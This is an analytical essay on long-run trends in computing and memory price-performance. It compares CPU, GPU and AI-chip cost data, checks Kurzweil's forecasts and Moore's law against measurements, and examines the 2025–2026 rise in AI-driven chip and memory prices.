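*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) attributes the move to chips with several processors, or cores, to the end of Dennard scaling. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chipmakers could double the number of transistors on a chip without making it run hotter. When this relationship broke down, heat limited clock speeds, and manufacturers added cores instead. Extra cores help a computer do many tasks at once, but they do little to speed up a single task that can't be divided.

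Coyle and Hampton therefore used two kinds of score from SPEC, a family of standard benchmarks. "Speed" scores measure how fast a machine finishes one task, and "rate" scores measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. They matched the scores with chip prices in constant dollars and estimated a separate growth rate for each of three periods. Their tables give annual falls in cost on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which convert to these doubling times:

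| Benchmark | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Integer, speed | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Floating point, rate | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Floating point, speed | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | Got worse |
| Average of the four | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |

Growth in CPU performance per dollar slowed twice. Over the 22 years, performance per dollar doubled fewer than seven times on average, and about nine times on the best of the four measures.

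The 21-year figure exaggerates the second slowdown because a poor result for floating-point speed dominates it. Without that result, the average for 2015–2022 is a doubling every 7.7 years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing, and chip shortages after 2020, may have pushed up the cost of floating-point performance. SPEC results also come mainly from high-end servers, so they may not represent laptops or phones.

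Coyle and Hampton's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their rate scores, before accounting for prices, fit that date because they improved at about the same pace until 2015. But their cost figures for CPUs show a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 on three of the four benchmarks.

### Graphics processors

A series that covers only CPUs can miss progress in other processors. Graphics processing units (GPUs) perform many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers designed them for video, but AI researchers have increasingly used them for machine learning since about 2010. By 2017, GPUs offered substantially more computing per dollar than CPUs.

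AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) used two sources to measure how fast the cheapest GPU computing was improving. Peak speeds and launch prices listed on Wikipedia suggested that performance per dollar grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubled every three to five years. The second source was archived pages from Passmark, a benchmarking site that ranks GPUs by measured performance per dollar. To limit the effect of outliers, AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 cards, which doubled every 3.7 years. Neither source showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017, but both rates were far below the tenfold gain every four years that AI Impacts had found for the previous quarter-century.

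AI Impacts warned that any remaining errors in its data would probably favour results its researchers considered plausible, because they had caught many of their mistakes by noticing results they couldn't believe.

A larger dataset gave a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from a research group that tracks AI and its hardware, covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

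| GPUs | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 | 2.5 years | 2.2–2.7 years |
| 26 common in machine learning | 2.1 years | 1.5–3.1 years |
| Best value each month | 2.95 years | 2.5–3.5 years |

Epoch suspects that the machine-learning figure partly reflects laboratories choosing better cards over time rather than improvements in technology. The slower growth among the best-value cards helps explain why AI Impacts, which also looked at the cheapest computing, found less progress.

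Epoch fitted one line to the whole period. Coyle and Hampton used the same 470 GPUs but allowed the growth rate to change in 2015. They found a doubling time of 2.1 years before then and 3.7 years after, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Epoch's doubling time of 2.5 years is therefore an average over a period in which growth slowed, much as Nordhaus's post-war average covered both a slump and a recovery.

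The shift from CPUs to GPUs raised the overall rate of improvement by an unknown amount, because Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much of the world's computing ran on each. They assumed that GPUs did 1% of it in 2006. If that share grew by 30% a year, the doubling time for all chips rose only slightly, from 3.3 years in 2005–2015 to 3.6 years in 2015–2022. If the share grew by 10% a year, the doubling time rose from 3.3 years to 16 years between the same periods.

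### Smaller numbers, more operations

A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter formats are less precise, but a chip can process more of them each second. Neural networks tolerate low precision, so chip designers have moved towards short formats. They have also added tensor cores, circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers, which makes up most of a neural network's computation.

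These changes make "operations per second" an elastic measure. The GeForce RTX 4090, a $1,600 Nvidia graphics card, shows how elastic. A reader who commented on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* listed its theoretical speeds in several modes:

| What counts as an operation | Trillion per second | Billion per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 32-bit | 83 | 52 |
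| Tensor cores, 16-bit | 330 | 206 |
| Tensor cores, 8-bit | 661 | 413 |
| Tensor cores, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1,321 | 826 |

The product's highest rating is 16 times its lowest, a difference of four doublings at the same price. Suppose a chart uses 32-bit operations at the start of a decade and the highest 8-bit rating at the end. If the underlying price-performance doubled every two years, it doubled five times in the decade, but the chart will show nine doublings, or one every 1.1 years.

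Whether the extra doublings are real progress depends on the user. A company that runs neural networks gets more useful work from 8-bit arithmetic, but a physicist who needs 64-bit precision gains nothing and may get less performance for the same money. In AI Impacts' data, 64-bit performance per dollar was flat for five years and then fell markedly, probably because designers sacrificed it for 32-bit speed.

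This source of growth is also limited, because going from 32 bits to 8 halves the length of a number twice and leaves only three more halvings before it is a single bit. At a fixed precision, growth has been slower and steadier. Epoch AI's *Peak performance hardware on different precisions* estimates that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, with a similar trend for 32-bit speed.

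### AI chips since 2023

The dataset behind Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* partly solves the precision problem by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in its number format. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore leaves the score unchanged.

Epoch added up the performance of 24 kinds of AI chip sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years.

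This is faster than Epoch's earlier figures. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a rate that implies a doubling time of 2.6 years. But the newer series is a poor basis for claiming acceleration, because it spans only 12 quarters and one big change in which chips people bought. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper chips to their successor, Blackwell. A series that started or ended a year earlier would have given a very different growth rate.

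A comparison over a longer period gives about the same growth rate as the 12 quarters. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, doubling about every 1.7 years, but part of that gain came from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacked.

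Recent progress looks much weaker in 32-bit arithmetic, the measure used in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Epoch lists the H200, a Hopper chip from 2024, at 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second and Blackwell Ultra, the processor in the GB300, at 80 trillion. The newer chip improves performance per dollar on this measure only if it costs less than 20% more.

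The choice of price also affects the comparison. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e, a chip specialised for neural networks, had almost six times the price-performance of Nvidia's H100. Epoch priced the Nvidia chip at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google had not been selling its chips, so Epoch used what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably get much less performance per dollar.

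### When the same chip costs more

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still gives 49% a year as the current growth rate. That figure is based on sales data that stop at the end of 2025, before demand for AI pushed chip prices up in 2026.

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, cost about $8,565 at launch in March 2025. Nvidia's own US store later listed it at $16,000, according to *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* in The New Indian Express. At that price, the same card provided 46% less computing per dollar than at launch. Memory chips were also in short supply, which made the cards more expensive to build.

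Rents rose as well. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recalls that before late 2025 most people in the industry expected the rent of Hopper chips to drop considerably as Blackwell arrived. Instead, one-year contracts for the H100 rose by 40% from their low point in October 2025, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* reports. By October 2026 the increases since January were larger still for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz:

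| Nvidia chip | Rise in rent since January 2026 | Computing per dollar of rent, compared with January |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 38% |
| B200 | 120% | 45% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 61% |
| H100 | 35% | 74% |

For someone who rented a B200 throughout the year, computing price-performance fell by more than half, a loss of about two years of progress at Epoch's rate of improvement.

These are market prices, and large companies with long-term contracts probably paid less. The increases also don't mean that the technology got worse, because when buyers compete for a limited supply, the price can rise faster than engineers improve the chip. Competition between suppliers can push prices down. Coyle and Hampton found that cloud computing prices in the UK fell fastest around late 2013, when a new rival entered the market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s.

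The rise in rents may also be temporary, although Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* projects that demand will keep growing faster than supply if present trends continue. For now, price-performance in the mid-2020s is rising when calculated from launch prices but falling when calculated from 2026 rents.

### Peak speed and delivered work

Nearly all the figures for GPUs and AI chips use peak speed, which engineers calculate from a chip's design. AI Impacts assumed that real speed was a roughly constant fraction of the peak, so that both would grow at the same rate, but that assumption has become harder to defend.

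A chip can't reach its peak speed when data arrives from memory too slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the speed of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.3 years, but the rate at which they could move data to and from memory doubled only every 4.1 years. Over a decade, that is a 20-fold gain in calculation speed but only a fivefold gain in data transfer.

Better software has the opposite effect, making chips' useful output grow faster than their peak performance. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the peak 8-bit computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. According to SemiAnalysis, Blackwell chips generate up to 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces) per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. But in Epoch's bit-weighted figures, peak performance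 per dollar less than doubled from the H100 to the first Blackwell chips.

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen faster than any hardware price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for leading models, halving roughly every four to five months. This decline reflects better algorithms and market forces as well as cheaper hardware, and the data cover only a few years. The figure is useful for estimating what AI will cost, but it can't be used to test a curve of calculations per dollar that goes back to 1900.

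### Kurzweil's forecast against his own data

Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) updates his chart, plotting the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023 in constant 2023 dollars. He describes the result as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth rather than the double exponential in his earlier books. He starts in 1939 to compare only programmable machines, but this also removes the slow decades before the war, which had produced much of the upward bend.

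The first machine on the chart, from Germany, performed 0.000007 calculations a second per dollar, and the last, from Google, performs 130 billion. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil gives the total gain as 20 quadrillion-fold. He raised it to 75 quadrillion-fold in a 2024 talk (transcribed by The Singju Post), after Nvidia released a chip that he rated at half a trillion calculations a second per dollar. A gain of 75 quadrillion-fold equals 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 1.5 years.

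That last step looks too big to reflect progress alone, since the new figure is nearly four times that of a machine from the year before. Epoch's data imply about 135 billion 8-bit operations a second per dollar for the GB200, the first Blackwell chip in its sales figures. Counting 4-bit operations would double this to about 270 billion, still well below 500 billion.

Kurzweil's formula forecasts 10¹⁶ calculations a second per $1,000 in 2023. His own data point for that year is 1.3 × 10¹⁴, lower by a factor of about 80. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) makes the same comparison and puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude. According to the formula, hardware should have reached 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2017.

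Choosing a different machine would narrow the gap but not close it. The most generous rating of the RTX 4090 works out to 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per $1,000, a twelfth of the forecast. Adjusting the forecast for inflation since 2000 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two.

Kurzweil also writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when his 2005 book came out. The formula predicts a gain of about 220,000 over those 18 years. The doubling times show where they part:

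| Period | Kurzweil's 2024 data | His formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2005 | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 2005–2023 | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |

On these figures, growth sped up slightly after 2005, though much less than he predicted. But a change in precision probably inflates the last point. It comes from a TPU v5e, an AI chip that can do 393 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, and 130 billion operations a second per dollar would correspond to a price of about $3,000. If the 2005 machine was doing 32-bit arithmetic, two of the 13.5 doublings since then came from the shorter format. Without them, the doubling time for 2005–2023 is 1.6 years, the same as before 2005.

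These measurements allow a rough check of the prediction of 24 to 29 doublings between 2000 and 2025. A high estimate assumes yearly doubling until 2005, then uses Kurzweil's data to 2023 and Epoch's rate after that, which gives about 20 doublings, or a millionfold gain. A low estimate uses Coyle and Hampton's average for CPUs before 2005, their rates for GPUs until 2022, and Epoch's rate after that, which gives about 12 doublings, or a roughly 4,000-fold gain. The low estimate leaves out the one-off gain from switching from CPUs to GPUs and most of the benefit of shorter number formats. The actual gain for someone who runs neural networks is probably between the two. Even the high estimate falls short of the prediction by a factor of more than ten.

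The shortfall affects Kurzweil's later dates. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces his date for the Singularity to an estimate that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. Starting from his 2023 data point, the date depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time after 2023 | 10¹⁶ per $1,000 | 10¹⁷ per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 years (Kurzweil's data, 2005–2023) | 2031 | 2036 |
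| 1.7 years (Epoch, AI chips) | 2034 | 2039 |
| 2.5 years (Epoch, GPUs) | 2039 | 2047 |

### The case for continued acceleration

In *122 years of Moore’s Law Tesla AI update* (2021), Jurvetson wrote that the computing power $1,000 buys had doubled every year for the past 35 years. That could be nearly right as an average even though growth slowed after 2005. Nordhaus's doubling times for 1985 to 2005 were close to a year, and Kurzweil's for 2005 onwards is 1.3 years. Together they average about 1.1 years.

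The 2023 LessWrong post predicted that faster growth would return, for much the same reason Kurzweil gave with his successive S-curves. It argued that studies of recent hardware cover only the GPU, and that the GPU's successor will bring computing back to the long-run curve. It also argued that, over the last century, anyone who extended a steady exponential by a decade would have predicted too little growth.

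This is a reasonable objection to a study that covers only GPUs. It is weaker against Kurzweil's data, because his chart uses the best machine of any kind. Since 2005 the lead has passed from CPUs to GPUs and then to specialised AI chips. The argument depends on shifts like these, yet price-performance still fell behind the curve. A forecaster who had extended a one-year doubling time from 2000 would have predicted too much growth.

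Readers also argued that the cost of calculation can't keep falling at an increasing rate, because transistors can't be smaller than atoms and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that the curve concerns price as well as speed, and that chips could become much cheaper to make. Another reader pointed to reports that Nvidia's margin on its best chips was 80–90% of the selling price. If competition removed that margin, performance per dollar would rise about tenfold with no new technology.

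The former chip designer who had calculated lengthening doubling times answered that this margin left out research and some production costs. Nvidia as a whole had $61 billion in revenue and $33 billion in operating profit in the year to January 2024. Giving up all of that profit would cut prices by about half, a one-time doubling of price-performance. AMD, which made the card in the original post, had almost no profit to give up.

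In Epoch's series, the average AI chip improved 2.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2025. This is in line with the tenfold gain by 2030 that the post gave for a steady exponential. Steady progress towards the post's thousandfold gain by 2030 would have required about a 15-fold improvement over the same period.

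## Memory per dollar, from Kurzweil's RAM charts to the price rise of 2026

A bit of memory has meant the same thing since the 1950s, whereas an "operation" can be anything from a 64-bit multiplication to a 4-bit one. Changes of number format therefore can't inflate memory per dollar as they do recent figures for AI chips. Memory per dollar ignores the large gains in memory speed, but it is still one of the cleaner tests of whether hardware has improved at a rising rate.

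People who write about memory often switch between three quantities. Bits per chip is how much memory a manufacturer can fit on one piece of silicon. Bits per dollar also depends on what the chip costs, and the memory in a typical machine depends on how much the buyer spends as well. If a new chip holds four times as many bits as the old one and costs twice as much, bits per chip rise fourfold and bits per dollar twofold. If buyers then spend three times as much on memory, the memory in a typical machine rises sixfold.

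These quantities can even move in opposite directions. The median computer in Nordhaus's data had less fast memory in the 1980s than in the 1970s, although memory had become far cheaper. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a recent example from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM chips used by AI processors. The maximum capacity of a stack doubled between the 2022 and 2023 generations, but the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025.

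### Kurzweil's RAM charts

Kurzweil's 2005 book includes three charts of random-access memory (RAM), the working memory of a computer. One plots bits of dynamic RAM (DRAM) per dollar from 1971 to 2018. *Capacity of dynamic RAM (bit) per euro*, a euro version published by Semiconductor Technology from A to Z, gives the chart's sources as the firm VLSI Research for 1971–2000 and the semiconductor industry's technology roadmap for later years. The figures for 2003 to 2018 came from the roadmap's 2004 update, so the last 14 years on the chart were forecasts when the book came out.

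The second chart starts around 1950 and follows RAM from vacuum tubes through separate transistors to integrated circuits. The third plots feature size, the dimensions of the smallest details on a DRAM chip.

The book gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for DRAM bits per dollar and a halving time of 5.4 years for feature size. Miniaturisation alone can't explain such fast growth in bits per dollar. Halving every length on a chip quarters the area of each memory cell, so at this pace the number of bits in a given area would double only every 2.7 years. The rest of the gain must have come from other improvements, such as better cell designs and cheaper manufacturing.

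A constant rate means steady exponential growth, and Kurzweil also described the chart that spans several technologies as exponential. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) made a stronger claim about information technology in general, calling its growth "actually double exponential". He said that price-performance was then doubling every year, and mentioned dynamic RAM as another measure that passes through different paradigms. But he didn't show that memory's doubling time had shrunk, and doubling every 1.5 years is slower than the yearly doubling he described.

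His chart for disks, *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar*, draws on old magazine advertisements, company websites and a list of disk prices by McCallum, whose computer data Nordhaus used.

### Six decades of memory prices

McCallum also collected memory prices, starting with the computers of 1957, and several of the best-known long-run charts of memory per dollar use his list. Comparing these prices with growth rates requires converting yearly price falls into doubling times, which is easy to get wrong.

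In his 2003 dispute with Kurzweil, Tuomi gave 30 months as the halving time for a price that falls by 32% a year. Kurzweil pointed out that the correct figure is about 22 months. After each year the price is 68% of what it was, so the halving time is

ln 0.5 / ln 0.68 ≈ 1.8 years.

The mistake may have arisen because a quantity that rises by 32% a year doubles in 30 months. When a price falls by 32% a year, the amount a dollar buys rises by 47% a year, because 1/0.68 is 1.47. Over a decade, that is a 47-fold gain, compared with 16-fold for a quantity that doubles every 30 months.

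AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* adjusted McCallum's prices for inflation and compared them with a second set from Objective Analysis, a market research firm. The doubling times below refer to memory per dollar:

| Dataset | Period | Yearly fall in price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum | 1957–2018 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| McCallum | 2010–2018 | 15% | 4.3 years |
| Objective Analysis | 1991–2019 | 33% | 1.7 years |
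| Objective Analysis | 2010–2019 | 12% | About 5.5 years |

McCallum's prices fell tenfold about every five years over the whole period, for a total drop of about 12 orders of magnitude. The long-run doubling time for memory per dollar matches Kurzweil's figure of 1.5 years, but after 2010 it was almost three times as long. At that slower rate, the amount of memory a dollar could buy grew less than fourfold from 2010 to 2018, whereas doubling every 1.5 years would have multiplied it by 40.

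The two datasets may not be independent, which weakens the evidence from their agreement. AI Impacts could not find out where Objective Analysis got its figures and thought they might come from McCallum. But in 2014 Muehlhauser and Rieber had already found a slowdown, using figures from a computer science textbook and an online database of technology costs. They described the trend in DRAM per dollar before the slowdown as almost precisely exponential.

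They also looked at SRAM, a faster and more expensive kind of memory. Its price fell steeply from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly after that, so its slowdown began about two decades before the one in McCallum's DRAM prices. None of these series shows the shrinking doubling times that a double exponential requires.

A single average can easily hide such a change. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) charts McCallum's memory and storage prices up to 2023. Its title has the direction backwards, because prices halved and efficiency rose. The 1.5-year halving time also fits the last decade of the chart poorly, at least for DRAM.

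### Why chips stopped quadrupling

Growth in the capacity of individual chips slowed before the decline in prices did. The economist Kenneth Flamm notes that from the mid-1970s manufacturers brought out a new generation of DRAM about every three years, each with four times as many bits as the last. People came to treat this doubling every 18 months as a revised version of Moore's law.

The computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, whom Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, date the end of this pattern to 1998. Patterson and Ma bring the record up to the 2020s:

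| Period | Growth in bits per chip | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 years up to 1998 | Fourfold every three years | 1.5 years |
| 1998–2006 | Twofold every two years | 2 years |
| 2006–2010 | One doubling in four years | 4 years |
| Since 2014 | Fourfold in more than ten years | More than 5 years |

On this measure the doubling time lengthened at every step, which is the opposite of acceleration. Prices could keep falling quickly for some years after 1998 because bits per dollar also depend on manufacturing costs and the maker's profit.

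Part of the explanation is how DRAM works, which Jim Handy, the analyst who published the Objective Analysis figures, describes in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The transistor leaks, so the memory has to restore every bit before its charge drains away. A capacitor that held less charge would need restoring more often, which limits how far designers can shrink the memory cell. Transistors in processors don't have to store charge this way, and manufacturers have shrunk them much more aggressively.

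Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and serves as storage in phones and laptops, has not slowed as DRAM has. Ma and Patterson say its capacity still doubles every three years, so the slowdown in DRAM does not come from a general limit on storing bits in silicon.

Ordinary DRAM kept getting cheaper until 2025. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of DDR4, a common type in personal computers and servers, cost 46% less in 2025 than in 2022. That implies a doubling time for memory per dollar of about 3.4 years, a little shorter than the average for 2010–2018, but three years is too short to establish a recovery.

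### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

Then prices rose by far more than they had fallen in those three years. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a public dataset that David Shim maintains, extends McCallum's list to the present. From mid-2024 it records the cheapest new memory module on Amazon each month. According to TechSpot (2026), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire published charts in August 2026 showing memory prices back at their 2007 level.

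Stanford lists prices in nominal dollars and leaves readers to adjust them for inflation. Over so many years, unadjusted prices understate how much cheaper memory has become. US consumer prices have risen by more than half since 2007, so a gigabyte that costs the same number of dollars as it did then is more than a third cheaper in real terms. Its real price matches that of a year somewhat later than 2007.

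How much prices rose depends on the product and the market. PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%* gives spring 2026 prices for an older type of chip on the spot market, where buyers pay the going rate for immediate delivery. Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI induced RAM apocalypse* (2026) and Slashdot's *Memory Prices Climb 500% In 12 Months* (2026) give retail prices for August 2026. The broadest estimate, from J.P. Morgan and cited by TechSpot, is that prices have risen more than 400% worldwide since the start of 2024.

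| Product | Earlier price | 2026 price | Increase | Memory per dollar, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-gigabit DDR4 chip, spot market | $3.20 (March 2025) | $74.10 (spring) | 23-fold | 4% |
| G.Skill DDR5 kit, retail | $100 (its lowest price) | $599.99 (August) | 6-fold | 17% |
| Smaller, slower kit, retail | $72 (2025) | $392 (August) | 5.4-fold | 18% |
| Memory worldwide, J.P. Morgan | Start of 2024 | Mid-2026 | More than 5-fold | Less than 20% |

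The spot price is a poor guide to what most people paid. A 16-gigabit chip holds two gigabytes, so a spot price of $74.10 is about $37 a gigabyte. In August the cheapest 32 gigabytes of DDR5, the newer standard, cost $379 in shops, or about $12 a gigabyte. A 128-gigabyte kit sold for $3,399, or about $27 a gigabyte, more than twice as much.

A fivefold price rise cancels 2.3 doublings of memory per dollar. That is three and a half years of progress at the long-run doubling time of 1.5 years, but about ten years at the slower rate since 2010. The earlier slowdown helps explain why the price rise undid so many years of progress.

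### AI's demand for memory

Demand from AI companies is the main cause. Language models produce their answers one token at a time, and Ma and Patterson explain that their speed in doing so depends mostly on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Models have also grown, and they keep more text in memory while they work. Manufacturers have therefore put more HBM around each processor. Nvidia's V100 had four stacks of up to eight DRAM dies (individual pieces of silicon), for a maximum of 32. Its Rubin generation has eight stacks of up to 16, for a maximum of 128, and each die can hold four times as much.

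HBM and ordinary DRAM are made with the same production capacity, so a manufacturer that makes more HBM has less ordinary DRAM to sell to makers of phones and personal computers. Tom's Hardware also reports the end of Crucial, Micron's consumer memory brand.

The shortage has spread beyond DRAM. TechSpot reports that flash memory prices have risen by 50% to 100%, and that laptops, phones and games consoles also cost more.

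### A shortage or a new trend?

Memory makers have gone through gluts and shortages before. In the mid-1980s they built too many factories, prices collapsed and Intel stopped making DRAM. Prices then rose in 1987–88. Kiel University's *Prize Decay for Memory Chips* attributes the increase to American trade restrictions and calls it very unusual, because the price of a new memory chip normally falls from around $100 to a few dollars within three or four years. Prices later resumed their decline, and the episode is hard to see on a chart that covers six decades.

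Hard disks are a less reassuring precedent. The cost of storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Muehlhauser and Rieber, writing in 2014, found that prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. More than two years after the floods, prices had still not returned to their earlier path.

Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, treat the 2026 price surge as a temporary departure from longer trends. They expect ordinary DRAM to become cheaper again in the long run, but HBM to become more expensive because taller stacks and denser chips are harder to manufacture. If they are right, AI companies, which depend on HBM, will get less memory per dollar while buyers of ordinary DRAM get more.

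Lemire also calls the increase a "historical anomaly", but he says prices will return to normal only if developers build AI systems that need less memory or manufacturers expand production.

Kwak Noh-Jung, chief executive of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, predicted that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever and that demand would exceed supply even beyond 2030. SK Hynix knows its order book and factory plans better than outsiders do, but it also benefits when customers expect a shortage, because they are more likely to order early and accept high prices. The forecast also depends on AI companies continuing to spend, and TechSpot notes growing fears that AI investment is a bubble.

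In early 2026 it was hard to tell whether RAM prices had peaked. Some retail prices in Germany fell in February, including a 20% drop for one 32-gigabyte kit, according to Tom's Hardware's *New report shows RAM prices are continuing to fall in Germany*. PC Gamer's *Relief that the worst is over* reported that DDR4 had dropped 10% to 20% below its peak. Tom Mainelli of the research firm IDC, in an article reposted on longform.social, agreed that increases were slowing but thought it too early to say that prices had peaked. His caution was justified, since in August some DDR5 kits still cost almost six times as much as a year earlier.

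The price rise looks like a shortage, though possibly a long one. No change in technology has made an ordinary DRAM chip five times as expensive to produce, and high profits give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. The slowdown that began around 2010 is better evidence of a change in trend, because it lasted for years and appears in chip capacity as well as prices. If the shortage ended, memory per dollar would probably go back to doubling every three to five years, rather than every 18 months.

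### Charts that can't show a price rise

Some of the standard charts would not show the events of 2025 and 2026 even if they were updated. According to a note from HolonIQ, its chart gives for each year the cheapest price recorded *until* that year, so the series can never go up. Nagy and colleagues similarly kept only the best performance so far.

Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) also uses McCallum's data and runs from 1957 to 2023 in constant 2020 dollars. Its description doesn't mention the rule, but the matching source and years suggest that HolonIQ's chart shows the same series. McCallum's own practice differed from the rule. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) quotes him as saying he generally listed the lowest-priced drives he could find at the time, so prices in a list of that kind can rise as well as fall.

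A hypothetical shortage shows what the lowest-so-far rule does:

| Year | Cheapest gigabyte on sale that year | Lowest price so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| 5 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| 6 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 7 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

In year 4 the price rises fivefold, but the right-hand column stays at $2.00, even though nobody could buy a gigabyte for that price in years 4 to 6. A chart of that column is flat from year 3 to year 6, which a reader would mistake for a pause in progress.

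The rule has little effect on a growth rate measured from year 1 to year 7, because both columns start and end at the same prices. It matters when the period ends during the shortage. Between years 3 and 5, the amount of memory a dollar buys falls by three quarters, but the record series shows no change. The rule also removes smaller ups and downs, so the points lie closer to a smooth line than actual prices do.

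Stanford's series avoids this problem for recent years because it records the cheapest module on sale each month, even if an earlier one was cheaper. Because it leaves out more expensive modules, its prices can still differ from what buyers paid for a particular speed or capacity.

A lowest-so-far chart also stays flat long after a shortage peaks, even as memory gets cheaper, because prices must first fall below their previous low. If they started at five times that low and fell by 36% a year, the long-run average, this would take about three and a half years. At 15% a year, the rate of decline in McCallum's data after 2010, it would take ten years.

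## Transistor counts from Moore to Our World in Data

Counts of transistors per chip avoid the price problems that complicate the records of computing and memory per dollar, because a shortage can raise a chip's price without changing the number of transistors on it. But the counts leave out the chip's cost, speed and area.

Moore's Law, the best-known claim about transistor counts, comes from Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. He published two versions, ten years apart, with different doubling times.

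### Moore's two forecasts

In his 1965 article, Moore looked for the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. Adding components divides a chip's fixed cost among more of them, but also makes a defect more likely. Tuomi reports that Moore put the lowest-cost number at about 10 for 1962 and 50 for 1965.

Moore also plotted actual chips, starting with a single transistor in 1959. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him recalling that the points reached 50 or 60 components in 1965 and fell close to a straight line on a log axis, with the count doubling every year. He extended the line by a decade, to 65,000 components in 1975.

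Moore had very little data. EEJournal describes slides that his colleague Harry Sello prepared in 1967 to illustrate the trend, using the chips with the lowest cost per component. They showed one device from 1959 and one for each year from 1962 to 1967, so only five date from 1965 or earlier. Moore's own figures for the number of components that minimized the cost per component imply a doubling every 1.3 years, which would have meant about 11,000 components in 1975.

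Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He divided the growth into three parts:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | About 100-fold | 6.6 |
| Total | About 65,000-fold | 16 |

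Cleverness mostly meant removing wasted space, such as the gaps that isolated one component from the next. Moore thought engineers had nearly exhausted this source of growth. The newest memory chips, charge-coupled devices (CCDs), already packed their components about as tightly as was practical, and he expected at most another factor of four from it. He thought the other two sources would continue at their old pace. Together they had produced a 640-fold gain in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. He forecast a slightly slower pace, with a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s.

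Tuomi calls this revision a slowdown, whereas Kurzweil, in his 2003 reply, calls it the correction of an error. Moore's text is closer to Tuomi's reading, because Moore wrote that yearly doubling had held and gave a reason to expect slower growth. But he only forecast the slowdown and did not claim that it had already happened.

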